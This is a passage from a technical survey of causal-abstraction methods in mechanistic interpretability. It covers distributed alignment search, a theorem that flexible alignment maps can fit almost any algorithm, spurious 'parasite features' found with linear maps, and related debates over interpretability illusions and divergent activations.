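Researchers normally consider only input-restricted interventions, which insert values that the network produces on some input, possibly after other swaps of the same kind. Setting a coordinate to a million would not qualify if no input produces that value. The restriction is convenient because the experimenter can run the network and the algorithm on the same source input without knowing which activation stands for which value. It also weakens the test, since Programs A and B in the opening section pass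 every intervention of this kind.

Sutter and colleagues also require the algorithm to take the same inputs as the network, and they treat the network's highest-scoring output as its answer. An algorithm whose answers differ from the network's on ordinary inputs therefore cannot match it.

### How DAS trains an alignment map

To use distributed alignment search (DAS), a researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm and the number of coordinates to reserve for each variable. Each training example consists of a base input and a source input. The researcher makes the swap inside the algorithm and records its answer, $y_A$. The network then runs with the corresponding swap under the current map, and gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to make $y_A$ more probable by minimizing

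$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum \log p_\phi\bigl(y_A \mid \text{base},\, \text{source}\bigr).$$

The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs of inputs that they held back from training.

The targets $y_A$ come from the algorithm, not from the network. A rotation can exploit this only to a limited extent, but a more flexible map can learn to compute the algorithm's answer and push the network's output toward it. DAS would not reveal whether the map or the network computed the answer, because it checks only the final output, not whether the coordinates reserved for a variable hold that variable and nothing else.

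### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. All finite texts qualify, as do all images of a given resolution.
2. No layer loses information, so two different activation vectors never become the same vector in the next layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some activation vector at that layer makes the rest of the network give that answer, with no tie.
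4. The order of computation can match. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with randomly drawn weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding, even though it looks the most demanding of the assumptions. Other networks can violate it, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. Sutter and colleagues also tested one of their own trained networks on 1,280,000 random inputs, ten times, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but this seems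 rare in practice.

### How the proof works

The idea is easiest to see for one layer and one variable $V$.

First, the proof considers the activation vectors $h$ that the network produces at this layer. It chooses $\phi$ so that each coordinate of $\phi(h)$ is enough on its own to identify $h$. Since no layer loses information, each coordinate also identifies the input. The algorithm computes $V$ from the input, so the coordinate reserved for $V$ determines its value.

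A swap then produces a vector with the source's serial number in one coordinate and the base's in the others. This vector identifies both inputs, which is enough to calculate the answer the algorithm would give after the swap.

Next, $\phi^{-1}$ has to map the mixed vector to an activation vector. No ordinary input leads to this mixed vector, so the activation vector can be chosen to make the rest of the network give the required answer. Such a vector exists by the third assumption, and vectors close enough to it give the same answer, so there are uncountably many to choose from. There are only countably many mixed vectors, so each can have its own activation vector, which keeps the map invertible.

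The proof then moves to the next layer and repeats the procedure, now including the activations that result from earlier swaps.

The fifth assumption covers the case where the base and the source are the same input. Such a swap changes nothing, so the network must already give the right output.

### A lookup table for two bits

An invented example shows how little the network has to contribute to an alignment. A network computes "p and q" with two hidden neurons that hold p and q, and it outputs "true" if they sum to more than 1.5. The candidate algorithm first computes $V$, which is true if p equals q, and then outputs "V and p". The algorithm gives the right answer on all four inputs, but no part of the network compares p with q.

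Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let $\phi$ send their hidden states to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate belongs to $V$. After a swap, the algorithm takes $V$ from the source and p from the base, so it requires these answers:

| Base input | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false | false | false | false |
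| (0, 1) | false | false | false | false |
| (1, 0) | true | false | false | true |
| (1, 1) | true | false | false | true |

The four entries on the diagonal are the network's ordinary answers. The other twelve correspond to mixed vectors, such as (1, 3) for a swap from input 1 into input 3. Three of these require "true", and $\phi^{-1}$ can send them to the hidden states (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3), each of which has coordinates that sum to more than 1.5. It can send the nine that require "false" to (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and so on down to (−9, 0). All 16 swaps then give the right answer, so the IIA is 100%.

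The same network fits a different algorithm equally well, such as one that first computes "p or q" and then checks that p equals q. Only the twelve off-diagonal entries need to change. Everything in the fit comes from the map except the network's four ordinary answers and its ability to output both "true" and "false".

A rotation cannot do this. The swap from (0, 0) into (1, 0) should give "true", but if $V$ has one coordinate, the hidden values after the swap sum to at most 1.21 at any rotation angle, so the network still outputs "false".

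The lookup table also can't be used to predict swaps that it leaves out. If we deleted one of its twelve entries, we could not work it out from the other eleven. The serial numbers are possible only because real numbers have unlimited digits. A standard 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than the number of prompts that a language model can receive. The theorem's construction therefore can't be carried out on real computers for most tasks, and experiments are needed to learn whether training can find some other map that works.

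### Flexible maps on the equality task

Sutter and colleagues first returned to the task from the opening section, deciding whether (a equals b) equals (c equals d). Each object is a list of four random numbers, and the network has three layers of 16 neurons. They compared three kinds of alignment map:

- The identity map leaves the activations alone, so each variable has to correspond to a set of neurons.
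- An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the activations, as in the original DAS experiments.
- A reversible network splits the activations into two halves and adds a learned function of one half to the other, then does the same in the opposite direction, and repeats this over several layers. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes every step, so the map is invertible however complicated the learned functions are.

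With orthogonal maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fit well in early layers and much worse in the third, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had reported. This suggests that the network computes the equalities early and has combined them by the third layer. But with a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the pattern disappeared and IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

Flexible maps also worked on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. As the network trained, progressively simpler maps began to succeed.

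The exception was the algorithm that stores only the identity of *a*. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem suggests that some map should fit. To investigate, Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on the training data. Even there, the reversible network could not get above 55% with 1,280,000 training swaps, but it exceeded 99% with only 1,000. They conclude that the map could memorize a small set of swaps but lacked the capacity for a large one.

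The trained network makes this algorithm especially hard to fit. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 45 times closer together than the closest pairs that did not. The activations still differ slightly from one object to another, but a map would have to magnify these differences to recover the identity of a. So even with a flexible map, an algorithm can fail to fit in practice if the network has nearly erased the information the algorithm needs. This failure depends on the size of the map and the amount of training data, and a larger map might succeed.

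### Networks with a known algorithm

An untrained network has no algorithm worth finding, so a skeptic might say that DAS simply needs a sensible network. A further experiment removes this excuse, because Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one particular algorithm. The task involves three comparisons between pairs of objects, which we can call P, Q and R, and two algorithms that always give the same answer:

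- Algorithm 1 computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", and outputs "true" if either is true.
- Algorithm 2 computes "Q" and "P or R", and outputs "true" if both are true.

To make a network use one of the two algorithms, the researchers reversed DAS. They fixed the alignment map as the identity and instead trained the network's weights until swaps between chosen groups of neurons in the second layer had the effects that the algorithm predicts. They then froze the network and searched for both algorithms in that layer.

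| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA with identity or orthogonal maps | IIA with reversible networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 1 | perfect or nearly so | perfect or nearly so |
| Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | about 75% | almost the same as for algorithm 1 |
| Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 2 | perfect or nearly so | perfect |
| Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 1 | about 65% | perfect |

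The simpler maps identify the right algorithm in both networks, and the flexible ones can't tell them apart.

One swap shows why the match with the wrong algorithm is suspicious. Suppose only P is true in the base input and only Q is true in the source input. Under algorithm 2, moving Q from the source into the base makes the output true, since P and Q are then both true. But both variables of algorithm 1 are false on both inputs, so a network that has learned algorithm 1 does not need to distinguish these inputs after the second layer. For the swap to succeed, the map has to use traces of Q that remain in the activations but that the network does not use for its answers.

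This is very good evidence that a high IIA under flexible maps does not identify an algorithm. The networks are small, but they are among the few for which the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used the indirect object identification task, described in the section on small logic networks. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. For "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Juana. If the order is ABAB, the answer is the second name.

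Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and trained each alignment map on a million swaps in the model's middle layer. Only the two larger models learned to do the task. Yet with reversible networks as maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes, and less accurately with the trained versions of the two smaller models. The researchers suspect that activations in small models become too similar late in training, which would make information about the names harder to extract.

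Checkpoints of the largest model show how the result depends on the map. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including before training. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

An untrained model has learned nothing about indirect objects, but its random layers preserve the words of the prompt, and for any given name, some activation vectors will make the model output it. A map that can extract the names and their order, and has learned which activations lead to which name, can do the task by itself, with the model doing little more than converting activations into output.

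Strictly, the theorem does not cover these models, since it assumes a network that solves the task. No map could align them perfectly on every possible swap either, because when the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its usual wrong answer. The two sentences in a randomly chosen pair are almost never identical, so this hardly affects the measured IIA.

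Finding these maps was sometimes difficult. For the smallest model, the training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps before suddenly dropping. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five more training runs of the largest model, they could not align one of them with the algorithm, even though it had learned the task. They attribute this to how they trained the map.

### Does the map work on new inputs?

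An obvious objection is that a map like the lookup table above is extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this and suggest that generalization should be central to tests of causal abstraction.

One of the paper's experiments supports the reply. In the main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When the training and test names were different, the maps could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The main text presents this as a general failure of the maps, but the appendix shows that on the trained model, reversible networks still gave perfect IIA with new names, and linear maps did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that does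 the task from one that doesn't, which the original test had not done.

Other results show the limits of this test. In the equality task, the objects are random numbers, so practically every object in the test data is new, yet maps for untrained networks still reached over 80%. In the networks trained to use algorithm 1 or algorithm 2, maps for the wrong algorithm worked on new objects just as well as maps for the right one. Testing on new objects can expose a map that has memorized particular names, but these maps had learned something that applies to all inputs of the same kind.

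Success on new inputs also depends on which new inputs researchers try. A construction in the discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* takes a valid abstraction for inputs 1 to $n$ and produces a model that behaves identically on those inputs but violates the abstraction on input $n + 1$.

### The dilemma and its precedent

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. The two-bit example shows how a rotation can fail where an unrestricted map succeeds. But a linear map could miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its order of magnitude for the symbol's position. Sutter and colleagues call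 the choice between missing such variables and accepting empty matches the "non-linear representation dilemma".

It is less clear how often the dilemma arises in practice. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation. But the dilemma may matter for the regression transformers, where Akyürek and colleagues recovered $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights more accurately with nonlinear probes than with linear ones. If those networks use the two quantities, a search restricted to linear maps could miss variables that a solver needs.

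A similar debate took place over probes, which can also do part of the computation. If a layer keeps all the information in the input, a probe of unlimited capacity can recover anything that can be calculated from that input. Researchers turned to interventions partly to escape this problem. The theorem shows that the problem returns if the intervention depends on a trained map of unlimited capacity.

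The earlier debate over probing produced several remedies. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which measure how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels. Others measured either the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity or the length of the shortest description of the labels given the activations. Arora and colleagues have since applied the control-task idea to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues say the probing debate was never resolved, and they offer no general rule for alignment maps either.

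Choosing the algorithm that fits with the simplest map would have given the right answer for the networks trained to use a known algorithm. But those networks learned their algorithm under the identity map, so testing the rule on them favors simple maps.

In a network that had learned the same task through ordinary training, which algorithm fit better depended on the kind of map. Linear maps fit algorithm 2 better, especially in later layers, where algorithm 1 fell to nearly 50%. One-layer reversible networks fit algorithm 1 better. Even very small ones fit it almost perfectly, but none fit algorithm 2 perfectly in the second layer. Sutter and colleagues suggest that algorithm 2 may not be a true description of this network. They may be right, but a researcher who used only linear maps would have concluded that algorithm 2 was the better description.

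### What the theorem means for regression solvers

The theorem applies only to algorithms that compute the same function as the network, so it doesn't make all regression solvers interchangeable. Ridge regression with a positive penalty and four steps of gradient descent give different predictions on some prompts, so at most one of them can match a given network exactly, whatever map is used. But Newton's iteration and the matching gradient descent always make identical predictions, so unrestricted maps might fail to tell them apart.

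The fourth assumption adds a smaller restriction. Ten Newton iterations equal 1,024 gradient steps, and an algorithm that stores the weights after each gradient step has too many variables to fit in a 12-layer network. But we can describe the same gradient descent with few enough variables by recording the weights only once per layer, after the steps that layer is supposed to complete.

A more serious gap is that Sutter and colleagues consider only discrete outputs, such as a choice between two names. Their proof relies on the answer staying the same when the activations change slightly. But almost any change in the activations slightly alters a regression prediction such as 1.4375.

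The proof can probably be repaired. Suppose that a layer has at least two neurons and that the rest of the network is a continuous function from the layer's activations to a single number. If the network can produce predictions both above and below 1.4375, the activation vectors that give exactly 1.4375 must separate those that give higher predictions from those that give lower ones. A countable set of points cannot separate a plane, or any higher-dimensional space, into two parts, so uncountably many vectors must give exactly 1.4375. The proof needs that many to give each mixed vector its own activation vector.

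The match also requires that the network be able to output every prediction the algorithm calls for after a swap. Networks that normalize their activations before the final readout may not be able to. Trained transformers also only approximate their solvers, so the match would hold only up to some error.

If the repair works, it changes what we can conclude from the earlier label flip. Flipping the stored labels before the last layer gave −0.191 along the weaker direction in network A, which ran gradient descent, and −0.684 in network B, which ran Newton's iteration. But this result depends on taking "flip the labels" to mean changing the stored labels from 1 and 0.5 to −1 and −0.5. With an unrestricted map, the same instruction could mean changing them to −1 and −0.14 in network B. Network B would then also give −0.191, and we would mistake it for a network running gradient descent. The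 label flip distinguishes the two networks only if the researcher decides beforehand how the network stores its labels.

### The defense of causal abstraction

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that the theory always allowed for assumptions about how networks store information. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) include a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts in linear subspaces, in their general theory. Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of translations. On this view, the claim that a network runs gradient descent is incomplete without such a class, for example linear maps.

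Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as an even stronger form of an older triviality argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that claims about which program an object runs become trivial if the rules for translating physical states into computational ones are loose enough. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. The theorem applies even under this requirement, because alignment maps give each variable its own coordinates and swaps have the right effects.

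They are inclined to count the unrestricted matches as genuine implementations, because such a match gives a researcher perfect control over the network in principle. But they think many of these matches lack explanatory value. A good explanation should predict what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the two pairs, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models and found that these variables helped predict how the models would handle new versions of a task.

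The distinction between implementing and explaining is reasonable, but this kind of control gives little insight into the network. In the two-bit example, a researcher can make the network behave as if it compared p with q only because the map already contains the twelve answers. The map shows where the network outputs "true" and where it outputs "false", but not how it computes "p and q".

They also suggest that the maps behind the theorem are hard to find in practice, and say that even reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that stores only the identity of *a*, but reversible networks fit the other algorithms almost perfectly, and the claim is also false for the untrained language models.

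Prediction is a good standard for rejecting memorized maps, but it helps less with choosing between algorithms that compute the same function. Algorithms 1 and 2 give the same answer for every combination of P, Q and R, so no new input of this kind can favor either. They could still lead to different predictions about further training. Suppose we retrain only the layers after the stored variables to answer "true" whenever Q is true. A network running Algorithm 2 stores Q, so it could adapt easily. Algorithm 1 does not distinguish an input where only Q is true from one where P, Q and R are all false, so the retrained layers would have to recover Q from traces that the algorithm had not been using. Sutter and colleagues did not run a test like this.

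Both sides agree that causal abstraction needs an assumption about encoding before it can identify an algorithm. Linear maps are the usual choice, and Geiger, Harding and Icard plausibly defend them on the grounds that later parts of a system can easily read linearly encoded information. But a linear map can also produce a false match, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in language models (*Parasite Features*, 2026).

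## Spurious features found with linear maps

Allowing only linear alignment maps excludes anything like the two-bit lookup table, but it does not guarantee a single answer. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, shows that a linear map can join two directions in a language model that the model does not connect, so that the model appears to use a variable it doesn't.

Suppose that the map is an invertible matrix and the variable has one coordinate. An interchange intervention then changes the base activations as follows:

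$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \bigl[r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\bigr]\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1.$$

The swap measures the difference between source and base along $r$, then moves the base along $w$ in proportion to that difference. For a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same unit vector. For a general linear map, they can point in different directions, and $w$ can be long, which amplifies the move.

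### When gender appears to control the verb

English verbs agree with the number of their subject ("the key is", "the keys are") but not with its gender. Suppose we add one neuron to a layer of a language model that gets this right. The neuron's activation $g$ is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model makes the same predictions as the original on every text.

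We can also test an absurd algorithm, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Using invented numbers, we assume that the layer also holds a number signal $n$, which is −2 for singular subjects and 2 for plural ones, and that the model predicts "are" when $n$ is positive. An invertible linear map can describe each state by the coordinates $g$ and $n - 2g$. For "the man", $g$ is −1 and $n - 2g$ is 0. If we copy in $g = 1$ from "the woman" and keep $n - 2g$ at 0, $n$ becomes 2 and the model predicts "are". The opposite swap changes $n$ from −2 to −6, and the model predicts "is". Both predictions match the absurd algorithm.

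The effect comes entirely from the choice of what to hold constant. With the coordinates $g$ and $n$, the same swap would change only the inert neuron and leave the prediction unchanged.

Rotations are less flexible. The best rotation here lies at 45 degrees to the two directions and moves $n$ by half the difference in $g$. For "the man", this changes $n$ from −2 to −1, so the model still predicts "is". But nothing in the model depends on the size of the new neuron's activations. If those activations were −3 and 3, the same rotation would move $n$ from −2 to 1, and the absurd algorithm would fit again.

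### The conditions

Sutter and colleagues call such a match a parasite feature. It requires a discriminative direction, along which the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of zero, at least $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ away. It also requires a steering direction, along which pushing the activations above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ produces one output and pushing them below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$ produces the other.

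Let $a$ be the distance that a swap moves the activations along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. An invertible linear map with the right effects exists if some $a$ satisfies

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < a < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}.$$

The lower limit ensures that even the smallest difference between classes, $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$, moves the most extreme ordinary state, at distance $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ from zero, past the far threshold when values are swapped between classes. The upper limit keeps swaps within a class harmless by ensuring that the largest difference within a class, $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, does not close the smallest gap between an ordinary state and a threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. In the gender example, the lower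 limit is about 1, and the map used $a = 2$. There is no upper limit because $g$ does not vary within a class.

A rotation cannot amplify, so the theorem for rotations requires $\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$, along with a limit on variation within each class. (As printed, its proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them fixes this.)

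Like the theorem on unrestricted maps, both proofs apply only when the network's ordinary answers already match the algorithm's. They therefore cover algorithms that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Strictly speaking, they don't cover the gender example, where the model ordinarily predicts "is" for "the woman".

The definition also includes an informal requirement that the two directions be "causally independent". Sutter and colleagues take it as a sign of independence if the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along one doesn't change the effect of the other.

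### Agreement and addition in real language models

Researchers can find parasite features without adding a neuron to the network. For the agreement task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia-1B and sentences with singular subjects, such as "The woman next to the counter". They compared ordinary rotations with maps that rotate the activations and then apply another linear transformation to only two of the coordinates. They trained each map on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 others. The slightly more general maps controlled the verb strongly, while the rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

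In Qwen2-1.5B, the best general map raised the probability of the intended verb number relative to the other by a factor of about 17, against about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium the factors were about 12 and 13, so rotations did just as well. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether those rotations had also found spurious features. For comparison, a map for genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B reached a factor of about 74.

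The addition task is more worrying because its hypothesis is more plausible than the idea that gender controls verb number. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark suggests that it computes whether the ones digits carry. They carry in 27 + 64, which the model correctly answers as 91. If we replace that carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should become 81. Rotations could not produce this effect, but the more general maps could when trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 items.

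Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to different points in the plane of the two transformed coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. The carry and no-carry prompts were clearly separated, but all of them lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, so moving a carry prompt to where the no-carry prompts lie did not subtract 10 from the answer. The answers changed only when a prompt moved a long way in a perpendicular direction. Without this test, a researcher could easily have reported the discovery of the carry variable. For genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

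They then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Each map worked on at least 96.6% of tests. No sensible addition algorithm adds 7 when the ones digits carry, so a map's success with 10 is almost no evidence that the model adds 10 for a carry. Deliberately wrong hypotheses like these are a good control for any alignment search and take little extra work.

Removing the plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is weaker evidence, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. The results also don't show that Llama has no carry variable, since it may store one nonlinearly.

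### A linear match between Newton's iteration and gradient descent

The same trick works on the invented regression networks. After two layers, network B, which runs Newton's iteration, holds the second label $y$ and its current prediction $p$ for the query (0, 1). The last layer uses $y$ but ignores $p$. On prompts with the example's two inputs, $p$ is always $0.875y$. Define two new coordinates:

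$$u = \frac{p}{0.875}, \qquad v = \frac{y - 0.36u}{0.64}.$$

On ordinary prompts, $u$ and $v$ both equal $y$. Let $v$ stand for the label in gradient descent and $u$ for the current weight, up to scale. Since $y = 0.64v + 0.36u$, copying only $v$ from a prompt with the opposite labels changes $y$ from 0.5 to −0.14, and network B outputs −0.191. Flipping the label in network A, which runs gradient descent, gives exactly the same output. Copying only $u$ gives +0.191, again as in network A.

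So a linear map can also produce the false match that the previous section attributed to an unrestricted map, but only for a narrow set of prompts. The right values, 0.64 and 0.36 here, depend on the eigenvalues of the data matrix, so tests on prompts with different inputs would show that the match is false.

### The earlier dispute over dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) started the debate over such effects. It describes a toy network with three hidden neurons. The network copies its input to the first and third neurons, leaves the second at zero, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so it reproduces its input using the third neuron. The first neuron is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but never varies.

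If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the third neuron changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons also changes the output to 5, but it does so by turning the hidden values (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The difference between the base and source values of the first neuron has activated the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap creates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

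They looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. They measured the share of the model's preference for the right name that a swap removes. A value above 100% means that the preference has reversed on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that MLP, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
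| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The null space contains every activation change that doesn't affect the next weight matrix's output. It makes up at least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP, because the matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768. Removing the null-space part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's.

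Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the null-space test to the toy network's third neuron, which both sides regard as the faithful choice. When they removed the null-space part, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5, so it produced only 20% of the full change. By this test, even the faithful direction would count as an illusion.

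However, the 20% figure depends on a vector of length 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define their swaps with vectors of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives an output of 5, and the third neuron passes, contrary to a footnote in the reply. The test still can't distinguish the third neuron from the supposedly illusory direction in this network, because that direction also gives 5. Only one direction in the hidden layer affects the single output, so both candidates reduce to it once the null-space part is removed. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction the faithful one.

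Wu and colleagues' broader argument does not depend on that calculation. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the next layer's null space. Overlap with the null space therefore reflects the network's geometry, not a fault in the explanation.

Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. In their view, a search that flips only 4.2% of answers has found nothing. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference for it has disappeared, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to choosing the name, so one that removes half of the preference still matters. In another experiment, on factual recall, they fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the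 source's answer.

Wu and colleagues were right that using the null space is not a fault in itself. The table contains better evidence for the original concern, because swapping one direction had a large effect but swapping the whole MLP had almost none. Swapping the direction alone must have broken up a combination that normally cancels or stays inactive.

The two sides then moved closer to agreement. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the revised version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The revised version's abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

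Parasite features are a wider class. Their discriminative direction need not lie in the null space, since later layers in real models may use gender to choose between "he" and "she". Their steering direction need not be dormant, because the number signal varies with the subject. Removing the null-space part would therefore not reliably expose a parasite. The objection to parasites is that the map connects two things the model keeps separate, so the reply by Wu and colleagues does not answer it.

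### Checking for abnormal activations

Swaps can produce activations that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the ordinary activations fill a disk of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, outside the disk. Swaps eventually produce points outside almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates.

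They also measured this divergence for three common methods, including a version of DAS. With each method, the altered activations differed more from ordinary activations than two samples of ordinary activations differed from each other.

Grant and colleagues consider divergence harmless if it leaves the behavior being studied unchanged, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes that the test doesn't detect. To reduce divergence, they added a penalty on abnormal activations when training the alignment map. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, this lowered divergence without reducing accuracy. A version that penalizes only the coordinates assigned to variables also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks.

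Such a check can exclude swaps that rely on dormant directions, which by definition do not vary on ordinary inputs. It is less reliable for parasites. In the gender example, swapping "the woman" into "the man" gives $g = 1$ and $n = 2$, which are the ordinary values for "the women". Only the opposite swap, which gives $n = -6$, looks abnormal.

### Sorting inputs by where an algorithm fits

An average score can hide that an algorithm fits some inputs well and others badly. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) draw a graph in which each point is an input that the model answers correctly. They connect two inputs if swaps in both directions have the predicted effects, then search for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

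They tested this on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(P and Q) or R". DAS found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.78. Sorting the cases showed that the match held when "P and Q" was false, in which case the answer is R. That place in the network held R but not the full answer. They repeated the procedure and found "P and Q", then P.

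They conclude that the network does not use the equivalent formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)". Finding "P and Q" supports this, but a network can hold the variables of both formulas, so the conclusion also requires "P or R" to fail the test.

One experiment tested whether Gemma-2-2B finds an item in a list of ten groups by its position. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, and the well-explained inputs were mostly questions about groups near the start or end of the list. Accuracy rose to 98% when a classifier based on the model's internal features selected the inputs.

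However, high accuracy within a group can be almost meaningless. In Llama-3.1-8B, a map for the language spoken in a city scored 14.3% overall but about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a swap that had no effect would still count as correct. Li and colleagues rightly treat this result as a failure of the map.

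Sorting rules out the claim that an algorithm fits all the data when it fits only part of it. It does not detect a parasite that works on nearly all inputs, such as the one for addition, because nearly every pair would be connected. How often untested pairs would fail is a separate statistical question.

### Which changes of representation preserve meaning

Two researchers may describe the same activations with different coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* gives conditions under which this makes no difference. It assumes that a valid abstraction already exists and that each variable has its own block of coordinates. Any invertible change within a block then preserves the abstraction. So does reordering the coordinates, if the researcher keeps track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Only these changes preserve every abstraction built on those blocks.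 A change that mixes blocks breaks at least one, though it may preserve others.

Suppose we have two bits and replace the first with a bit that records whether the two differ. To set the original first bit to 0, we now have to copy the second bit into the new first position. This no longer sets a variable to a fixed value, so the new coordinates do not keep the two variables separate.

The paper also describes a small experiment on synthetic data with autoencoders, networks that encode data and then reconstruct it. One was the reference, and four of ten others reconstructed the data well enough to use. Edits to a block in the reference network worked in all four after they were translated. The normalized error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The experiment used labeled examples to match blocks to concepts, and the networks' design matched the way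 the data were made.

The theorem means that researchers need not agree on the coordinates inside a block. If we already know that gender and number are the right blocks, it also shows what is wrong with the gender map, which mixes them by replacing $n$ with $n - 2g$. But the theorem takes the blocks as given. If they were $g$ and $n - 2g$ instead, $n$ would be the mixed coordinate, and the theorem doesn't determine which pair is right.

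## What a finite number of interventions can establish

An interchange intervention accuracy of 0.98 is an estimate from a sample, and the true figure may be lower. If a researcher tried hundreds of candidate circuits and kept the best one, chance probably raised its score. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Same behavior, different mechanism* which claims about a network's workings a finite experiment can establish, and how many trials that takes.

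### The nearest mechanism that would make the claim false

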